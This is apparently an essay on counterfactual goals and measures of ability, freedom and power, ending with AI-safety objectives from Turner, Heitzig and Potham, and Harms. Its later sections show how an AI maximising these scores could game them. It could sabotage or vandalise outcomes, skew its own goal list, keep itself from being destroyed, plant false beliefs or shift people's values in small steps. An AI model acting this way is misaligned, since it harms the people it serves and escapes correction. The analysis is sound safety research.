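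Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people thought they would change more if they lost a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than if they changed their minds about a controversial moral issue like abortion. Memories also mattered more than preferences. The judgments depended partly on how much people expected a change to affect their relationships, which may be why a new taste in music seems to change a person so little.

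But someone can change a great deal and still be the same person. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that studies like these measure how similar people think someone is to his earlier self, not whether they think he is literally the same individual. If an old friend has become cruel, you may say he isn't the man you knew, but he still owes you the money he borrowed. Participants rated even the Jim with no conscience less than one point above the neutral answer of 4. They were also judging people who changed during their lives, whereas the caretaker's counterfactual may be about a woman who had always been different.

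The answers may also depend on who is judging. People think only some of a person's desires belong to their "true self" (Strohminger, 2017), and experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe suggest that they tend to include the desires they themselves approve of. The vicar might therefore think the caretaker's faith is part of her true self, while her atheist brother thinks it hides her true self. We can't settle what she could have wanted by asking either of them.

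### The same woman, or someone else in her place

"If the caretaker had wanted the church to burn" could be about the caretaker herself with another goal, or about some agent with that goal in her position, with her keys, her paraffin and her knowledge of the building. We use the second reading whenever we give advice. When Ana's friend says "If I were you, I'd go to the bookshop", she is imagining someone with her own love of novels in Ana's position, and it doesn't matter whether Ana could have loved novels.

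The philosopher Saul Kripke's work on essential properties shows how the two readings can differ. In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, he argued that a person's origin is essential to her but that even very important facts about her life usually are not. The Queen could not have had different parents, though she could have become a pauper, and Hitler might have spent his life quietly in Linz. On this view, the caretaker could have been an arsonist and still have been the same woman, as long as she came from the same egg and sperm.

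Now suppose the hospital had sent the caretaker's parents home with another baby, who grew up to have the same job and keys but hated the church. This woman would be in the caretaker's position, but she would be a different person. If the caretaker herself had grown up hating churches, she would still be the same person, but she would probably never have applied for the job, and someone else would have the keys.

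David Lewis thought that nobody exists in more than one possible world. On his view, the caretaker could have wanted the fire if someone in another world wants it and resembles her closely enough, in the respects that matter, to be her counterpart. Which respects matter depends on the conversation. If her sister is talking about their childhood, a woman with the same parents and early years who wants the fire may count as a counterpart, so the caretaker could have wanted it. If the vicar is talking about her character, perhaps only devout women count, and she could not have wanted the fire if none of them does. Lewis thought that the sister and the vicar could both be right.

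Kripke objected that Lewis's counterpart theory replaces a question about a person with a question about someone else who resembles him. Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 presidential election, might care a great deal whether he could have won, but not whether someone like him wins in another world. Lewis replied that Humphrey himself could have won, and that the counterpart's victory is what makes this true. Whoever is right, a counterpart has to resemble the person, whereas someone in her position may have nothing else in common with her.

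The difference affects the result of resampling. Suppose the reference distribution assigns probabilities to what the caretaker wants to do with the paraffin, with 0.6 for filling the lamps, 0.3 for cleaning the candlesticks and 0.1 for burning the church. Suppose also that someone who had her keys and wanted to burn the church would succeed with probability 0.8. If the caretaker had lived a life that made her want to burn it, she would have had the keys with probability 0.1, and without them she would have failed.

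| How we treat the goal of burning the church | Probability that it burns |
|---|---|
| We give it to some agent in her position | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| We give it to her, and change her life to fit | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 |
| We decide she could not have had it, and leave it out | 0 |

If we leave the goal out, we also have to decide how to reassign its probability. Dividing it proportionally among the other goals raises the probability of filling the lamps from 0.6 to 0.67, so we are no longer drawing from the original distribution.

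An insurer who wants to know how much damage the holder of the keys could do needs the figure of 0.08, even if this particular caretaker could never want the fire, because the next one might. People who write constitutions similarly consider what a president with bad aims could do, even if the current president has good ones. The vicar who wonders whether the church is safe tonight needs a forecast of what the caretaker will actually want, which the reference distribution doesn't give him on either reading.

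The same-position reading is also enough to explain how Ana's wish for coffee led her to turn left, provided that her position includes her beliefs and the way she chooses. The explanation depends on whether someone who chose as Ana does would turn right if they wanted a book. So we can also learn something by assigning a person a goal they could not have had, as we could with the God who could not deceive, as long as we remember that we may be describing someone else.

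We need the same-person reading when the question is about a particular person's own life. If Ana regrets that she never wanted to be a doctor, her regret is about herself, not about some other woman who might have lived in her flat and gone to medical school. A biographer who writes that Luther could have remained a loyal monk is likewise making a claim about Luther, and has to support it with facts about him. Someone who praises the caretaker for not becoming the embittered woman she might have been also means that the caretaker herself could have become that woman.

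For passing aims, we rarely have to choose between the readings. Harms's queen, who doesn't care about the colour of the palace gates, could easily have preferred red, and she would still have been the same queen with the same painters. But suppose we ask whether it is up to her to have her daughter killed. Someone else on the throne who wanted it could give the order, and the guards would obey. If the queen could never bring herself to want it, we can say that her office comes with this power, but it is less clear whether she is able to use it. Keith Lehrer raised this doubt about ability in general.

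## What happens when ability, freedom and power are measured by varying goals?

Whether the queen is able to have her daughter killed depends on what ability is. One well-known way to decide is to consider what would happen if she chose differently. Philosophers have defined power and freedom in similar ways, and AI researchers have turned some of these definitions into formulas that a machine could maximise. Imagined goals are then used to measure ability, power and freedom.

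### Could he have taken a red sweet?

In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore pointed out that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five minutes. He had done neither, so the difference can't lie in what he did. Moore suggested that "could have" often means "would have, if I had chosen". He would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would have failed to run the two miles even if he had chosen to. Both claims can be true even if earlier causes determined his choice.

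Keith Lehrer replied in 1968 by imagining that he is offered a bowl of sweets. Some of them are small, round and red, and they remind him of drops of blood. His horror of them is so strong that he can't choose to take one. On Moore's analysis he could have taken one, because he would have done so if he had chosen to, but he seems to have been unable to.

A causal model shows what has gone wrong. The horror keeps his hand out of the bowl by preventing the choice, so replacing the equation for the choice removes what made him unable. We could instead intervene earlier and change what he wants. Suppose he wants to eat a red sweet to win a bet, but the horror remains. He still leaves the bowl alone, which is the right result.

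Changing the wish doesn't help as much with the queen. Her love for her daughter stops her from giving the order, and that love is part of what she values. If we give her a settled wish for her daughter's death, we have probably removed the love. So goal resampling can detect an obstacle outside a person's goals, such as a phobia or a locked door, but not one made up of the goals themselves. Moore considered adding that the person could have chosen differently. But if that means "would have, if she had chosen to make that choice", we can ask Lehrer's question again about the earlier choice.

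J. L. Austin raised another difficulty in 1956. A golfer misses a short putt and is annoyed, because he could have holed it. He chose to hole it and he tried, so "he would have holed it if he had tried" is false. Ability seems to depend on how reliably someone succeeds, so the formal measures below use probabilities.

### Power and luck

Alvin Goldman applied the idea to power in 1972. Roughly, someone has power over an issue if it would go one way if they wanted it to, and the other way if they wanted that instead. Both conditions are needed because a man who wants the sun to rise gets his wish every day, but he has no power over the sunrise, since it would also happen if he wanted darkness. By this test, the queen has power over the colour of her gates, as Harms thought.

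Brian Barry's *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980) distinguishes getting what you want from making a difference to what you get. Your luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, your success is the probability of getting it if you try, and your decisiveness is the difference between them. For example, if a resident writes to the council about which trees to plant, her decisiveness is how much writing raises the probability that it plants the ones she wants.

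| | Chance of success without a letter | With a letter | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben wants oaks, as the council does | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Clara wants elms | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Ben will probably be happier with the trees, but Clara's letter has more effect. Barry did not equate decisiveness with power, because decisiveness depends on what people happen to want. If Ben had wanted elms, his letter might have had as much effect as Clara's. To compare their power, we have to consider how each would do if their wishes varied.

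Because decisiveness is a difference, it can rise when luck falls, even if Ben is no more likely to get what he wants. If the council resolved to plant no oaks unless Ben wrote to ask for them, his luck would fall to 0 and his decisiveness would rise to 0.95, but his chance of getting his oaks would not increase. This is harmless if we are only measuring Ben's influence, but it would matter a great deal if someone told the council to maximize his decisiveness.

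### Ceasing to want what you can't have

In a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. He corrected this definition in 1969, acknowledging that it would let people become free by giving up their desires, or let a tyrant free his subjects by conditioning them to want nothing he forbids. A prisoner who has learned to love his cell is still not free to leave it. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not the person wants to take them.

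This constrains the reference distribution, Q. Suppose the council closes the road to the bookshop. Ana wants a book on 40% of mornings, so she gets what she wants on only 60%. A year later, she wants coffee every day. If Q follows her actual wishes, her score rises from 0.6 back to 1, just as it would if the road had reopened. If Q gives each goal a probability of 0.5 throughout, her score stays at 0.5.

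Philip Pettit agrees with Berlin, and argues that people can't free themselves by flattering the powerful either. Suppose the road to the bookshop belongs to a man who lets Ana through because he likes her. She can reach either shop, whichever she wants. But she is still at his mercy, and Pettit thinks she is free only if both choices are open to her whatever *he* wants her to choose. To test for this, we have to vary the owner's goals as well as Ana's. The formal measures mostly vary the goals of the person they measure and hold the more powerful party's conduct fixed, so someone with a reliably kind master can score as high as someone with no master.

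### No goal worse off

In 2020 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, used varied goals to explain why people might want an AI they can correct. He argued that we mainly want it not to get in our way, whatever we turn out to want. He calls an AI non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

V(goal, AI on) ≥ V(goal, AI off)

Here V is how well the person could expect to do if they pursued that goal with the abilities they actually have.

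In Turner's example, a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, she chooses between doughnuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses for her, and it can also choose pancakes, which she couldn't get by herself. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who would rather have doughnuts or dogs, and one that always picks doughnuts obstructs anyone who would rather have dogs. Any fixed choice obstructs someone, so an AI that doesn't know her goal has to let her influence the outcome, for instance by adding pancakes to her options and letting her choose.

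The definition doesn't require weighting the goals, because if nobody would do worse with any goal in the set, the average over those goals can't fall, whatever probabilities Q gives them. But someone still has to choose the set. Turner leaves out silly goals, such as that nobody should ever switch on an AI, which every AI obstructs. He also allows for small losses, since almost any event will make some goal slightly harder to achieve.

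Comparing an AI's effects with what would happen if it were off gives odd results when things would have gone badly anyway. Turner mentions that if a hostile AI were about to kill everyone, an AI that killed everyone first would not count as obstructive. The result also depends on the person's abilities, since a sufficiently brilliant person could work around an AI that would ruin everyone else's plans.

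### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot whose purpose is to increase people's power. It neither knows nor guesses what anyone actually wants. For each person it calculates

power = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> C(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

C(*g*) is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, with a small discount for delay. The sum covers all the goals on a list of things people might want. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power.

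Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, it gives extra weight to goals that can be achieved reliably. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup> = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of possible outcomes, makes four goals attainable with probability 0.5 each. This gives 4 × 0.5<sup>2</sup> = 1, or 0 bits.

The robot needs a model of how people would pursue each goal, including the mistakes they would make, and this makes it careful not to overwhelm them with options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it should offer a person with reliability β about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. By our arithmetic, the person would then pick the option she meant to only about 53% of the time, so following the formula means accepting quite a lot of error in exchange for variety.

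They tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and a green square. The robot wasn't told that the person wanted to reach the square, and it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows well that a helper can be useful without knowing what anyone wants, although opening a door is an easy case because it helps with many goals and hinders none.

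The formula also has less welcome consequences. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate better. It would usually let people pause it, but disable a button that would destroy it, because losing the robot would permanently reduce their power.

A measure of power could also leave out goals. Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure, is the most information that a person's actions could pass on to later states of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which this measure fails badly. A helper can connect a person's controls either to seven switches that don't matter to any of her four possible goals, or to the goals themselves. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and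 the goals only 3.7. A helper that maximised empowerment would therefore connect her controls to the switches, and she would be unable to achieve any of the four goals.

It isn't enough for outcomes to depend on a person's goals, either. Suppose a helper brings Ana coffee whenever she asks for a book, and a book whenever she asks for coffee. An observer can tell what she wanted from what she got, just as if the helper had obeyed, but she never gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure of how much outcomes reveal about people's goals can guarantee that people attain them. So they have good reason to ask how often a person would achieve each goal, even though this means asking about goals she may not have. The answer is only as good as the model of how she would pursue those goals, and, as we saw, we can't infer from her behaviour alone how she would act with another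 goal.

### Harms's formula

Harms wanted to measure how far the world listens to what a person does. His formula from 2024 is

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

E stands for an average, and the other symbols mean the following:

- x is the environment, including how the AI behaves.
- v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from Q. Each assigns a number to every outcome.
- d is the outcome when the person acts as someone with values v would, although her true values are v′.
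- d′ is the outcome when her true values are v′ and she acts on them.
- v(d) and v(d′) are what these outcomes are worth according to v.

We therefore judge both outcomes by the same values, v. In the first term the person acts on those values, and in the second on other values drawn at random.

Harms uses a queen called Alice to explain why to separate an agent's true values from the ones she acts on. Pizza is worth 80 to Alice, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Someone with randomly drawn values would be equally likely to order any of the three, so the second term is the foods' average worth to Alice, 13.3.

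| What Alice's servants do | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each other food 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and serve the favourite they can read in her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants who read Alice's face give her pizza every time, so she is better fed than before. But her orders make no difference. She would still get pizza if she ordered broccoli as an experiment, so Harms counts her as powerless. Goldman's two conditionals, taken on their own, would count her as powerful, because she would get cake if she wanted cake. The formula also gives 0 if the servants force her to say "Pizza, please" whatever she wants, because her values then have no effect on her orders.

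Harms subtracted the second term so that 0 would mean having no power. That term serves much the same purpose as luck in Barry's equation, and it creates the same opportunity.

### What the subtraction rewards

In 2025 Harms reported that an AI maximising his formula would have a reason to ruin the world. We show why with a small example, using our own numbers and arithmetic.

Ana may have either of two goals, coffee or a book, and Q gives each a probability of 0.5. Each outcome is worth 1 under the goal it satisfies and 0 under the other. Her request always shows which goal she is acting on, and her helper can also tell what she truly wants.

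An obedient helper brings whatever she asks for. In the first term, she asks for what is best under v and gets it, which is worth 1. In the second, she asks for what is best under v′, which is also best under v half of the time, so the average is 0.5. The helper scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A saboteur compares Ana's request with her true goal. He obeys the request if they differ, but if they match he does something worth −10 to both goals, such as flooding the whole street. In the first term they match half of the time, so the average is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. In the second they always match, so the average is −10. The saboteur therefore scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, eleven times as much as the obedient helper.

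In real life people usually ask for what they want, so he would flood the street almost every morning and obey only in cases that almost never happen. Greater damage would raise his score further, since an outcome worth −L gives a score of (1 + L)/2. If the worst possible outcome were worth −100, as it is in Harms's example with Alice, he could score 50.5.

Without the subtracted term, the obedient helper scores 1 and the saboteur scores −4.5. We drew the goals exactly as before, so the problem is subtracting something the helper controls, not the resampling. If we subtracted a fixed 0.5 from both scores, the obedient helper would still come out ahead, by 0.5 to −5. Turner's comparison is safer because an AI that has never been on can't sabotage the world in which it is off.

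Unlike the saboteur, a helper can exploit the subtraction without knowing what Ana truly wants. A vandal, for example, could bring Ana whatever she asks for and then burn down the other shop, making the outcome worth 1 under the goal she expressed and −10 under the other. The first term is 1 and the second is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so the vandal also scores 5.5. Harms noted a risk of this kind in 2024, writing that an AI could raise the score by making worlds that suit one set of values terrible for the others.

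He discusses two repairs. The simpler one drops the subtracted term. The other keeps it but draws a third set of values for it, so that her true values and the ones she acts on are independent in both terms. The table gives the scores for our three helpers.

| Helper | Original formula | Without the subtracted term | With a third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sabotages when request and true goal match | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
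| Obeys, then burns down the other shop | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The third draw puts the saboteur behind the obedient helper but leaves the vandal ahead. Dropping the term removes the vandal's lead, but he still ties with the obedient helper because Ana wants only one of the shops on any given morning.

Harms has a different worry about dropping it. If Ana's request is unclear, the AI would do whatever suits the most probable goals in Q. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI might accumulate power for itself until she explained what she meant. He discarded the formula and kept it only as a warning.

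Resampling weakens the penalty for sabotage, though it doesn't cause the reversal. With two goals, the request matches the true goal in half of the draws, but with 1,000 equally likely goals it matches in only one draw in 1,000. Even without the subtracted term, the saboteur then scores 1 − 11/1,000 = 0.989, against 1 for the obedient helper. The scores differ by only 0.011, although the obedient helper almost always does what Ana wants and the saboteur almost always floods the street. A saboteur slightly better than the obedient helper at carrying out insincere requests would score higher.

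Heitzig and Potham's measure has a milder version of this problem. A robot that makes 999 goals attainable and blocks only Ana's actual goal scores almost as high as a robot that makes all 1,000 attainable. This happens because the measure ignores what people actually want, and it is hard to avoid without bringing back the trouble Berlin found.

### Which goals to count

Harms first considered using the values people actually have as Q. In our example, if Q gives coffee a probability of *q*, an obedient helper scores 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.5 if the two goals are equally likely, 0.18 if *q* is 0.9, and 0 if Ana is certain to want coffee. An AI that was already perfectly obedient could then raise its score by making her wishes more random. So Harms fixed Q in advance, which removes this incentive but leaves open which Q to use. He gave simpler values higher probabilities, a choice he calls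 somewhat arbitrary.

With Heitzig and Potham's measure, how the list divides up goals can affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot has time to clear the snow from only one of two lanes. The left lane has three cafés, and the right lane has one café and a bookshop. Ana can also stay at home, and she can be sure of reaching anything in the lane the robot clears.

| List of goals | Left-hand lane cleared | Right-hand lane cleared |
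|---|---|---|
| Home, coffee, a book | log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit | log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Home, each of the four cafés, a book | log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits |

The robot clears the right-hand lane if the goal on the list is "coffee" and the left-hand lane if the goals are the individual cafés, even though Ana and the street are the same in both cases. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formula from a set of axioms, but the axioms don't determine which list to use. One of them requires every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, and both lists can meet it. Another makes the result depend only on how attainable the goals are, so a trip to a fourth café counts for as much as the chance to leave the country if both are equally attainable.

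In 1979, Charles Taylor made a similar objection to counting freedoms. Communist Albania had banned religion, but it had so few traffic lights that its people might have faced fewer restrictions per day than Londoners. Most of us think religion matters more than traffic lights, and a formula will reflect that only if we build the judgment into it. In a goal-based measure, the obvious places to do so are the weights in Q or the wording of the list.

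A robot that helped to write its own list of goals would have an incentive to skew it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" sets of goals and wishful thinking about how well people are doing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that a robot maximising such a measure can game the choice of goals. In our example, it could give Ana an extra bit without clearing any snow by counting every table in the café as a separate goal.

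Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise, in which the robot gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight, becoming more like an ordinary assistant as it learns. But a robot that had become certain Ana only wanted coffee would see no loss in leaving the bookshop snowed in, even if the snow was the reason she had lost interest in books. They propose controlling how fast the robot learns and forgets. This could limit the problem, but it would also make the robot less useful to someone whose wishes are settled.

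Q may also include goals that Ana could never have had. This is acceptable in a measure of what her position lets its holder do, as it was for the insurer who worried about the church keys. It is harder to justify a morning's work keeping a path open for Ana in particular if no version of her would take it.

### Help that changes the goal

A fixed Q has a blind spot of its own. Since the score doesn't depend on what Ana actually wants, an AI gains nothing directly by changing her wishes, but it loses nothing either. If hypnotising her were a convenient step towards giving her more power, it would hypnotise her. Harms saw this in 2024 and multiplied the AI's contribution to her power by a second factor:

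score = gain in power × similarity

The gain is relative to an AI that does nothing. The similarity compares how probable her various values are given what the AI does with how probable they would be if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Harms mentions e<sup>−D</sup> as one measure of similarity, where D is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose Ana would want coffee with probability 0.6 and a book with probability 0.4 without the AI, and a conversation with it swaps these probabilities. D is then 0.081 and the similarity is 0.92, so the AI loses 8% of its score. It loses the same 8% whether it recommended a good novel or hypnotised her. Harms recognised that his factor would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy, and said he knew of no better formula.

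Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, pointed out in the comments that the factor would also stop the AI from protecting people. If an advertiser would have changed Ana's wishes while the AI did nothing, the AI loses points for defending her, because her wishes then differ from the baseline. This would perhaps be true even if she asked for help. He also wondered what the world would be like if the AI did nothing. Harms had noted that people would probably switch such an AI off and build another. If the new one would have changed their values, the original would have a reason to change them in the same way.

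Harms agreed and added that the problem was worse than Wei Dai had said, because the AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them. He suggested comparing Ana's values with what they would be if the AI froze for just one minute. The AI could then build her a fortress against propaganda when she asked for one, since pausing construction for a minute would barely affect what she wants.

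But a one-minute baseline would let the AI change her gradually with almost no penalty. If it moved the probability that she wants coffee from 0.6 to 0.4 in 1,000 equal steps, each step would change the similarity by less than one part in a million. Even if we multiplied all 1,000 similarities together, the product would be above 0.999, compared with 0.92 for making the change at once.

Wei Dai more broadly questioned the purpose of the approach. He had understood that an AI open to correction would spare us from having to understand human values. But if we don't understand them, he asked, how can we stop our own AI or someone else's from manipulating them? Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disturbing them, though he thought this was different from having to specify those values before building it. He is right that these differ,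 because an AI could learn about Ana as it went along. But it would still need to know which changes she would object to, and Byrnes's argument about manipulation gives a reason to doubt that it could learn this from a better model of her.

Harms now trusts examples more than formulas. When Wei Dai asked how anyone would collect examples of manipulation while confused about what values are, Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a narrow set of familiar tasks, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. Another commenter suggested giving each request a budget of influence, so that a request to learn about philosophy would allow roughly as much influence as a normal lesson has. Harms liked the idea but imagined a propagandist who pays AIs to instil certain opinions in the people they serve. An AI could give a neutral lesson and sell the propagandist the influence left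 in its budget.
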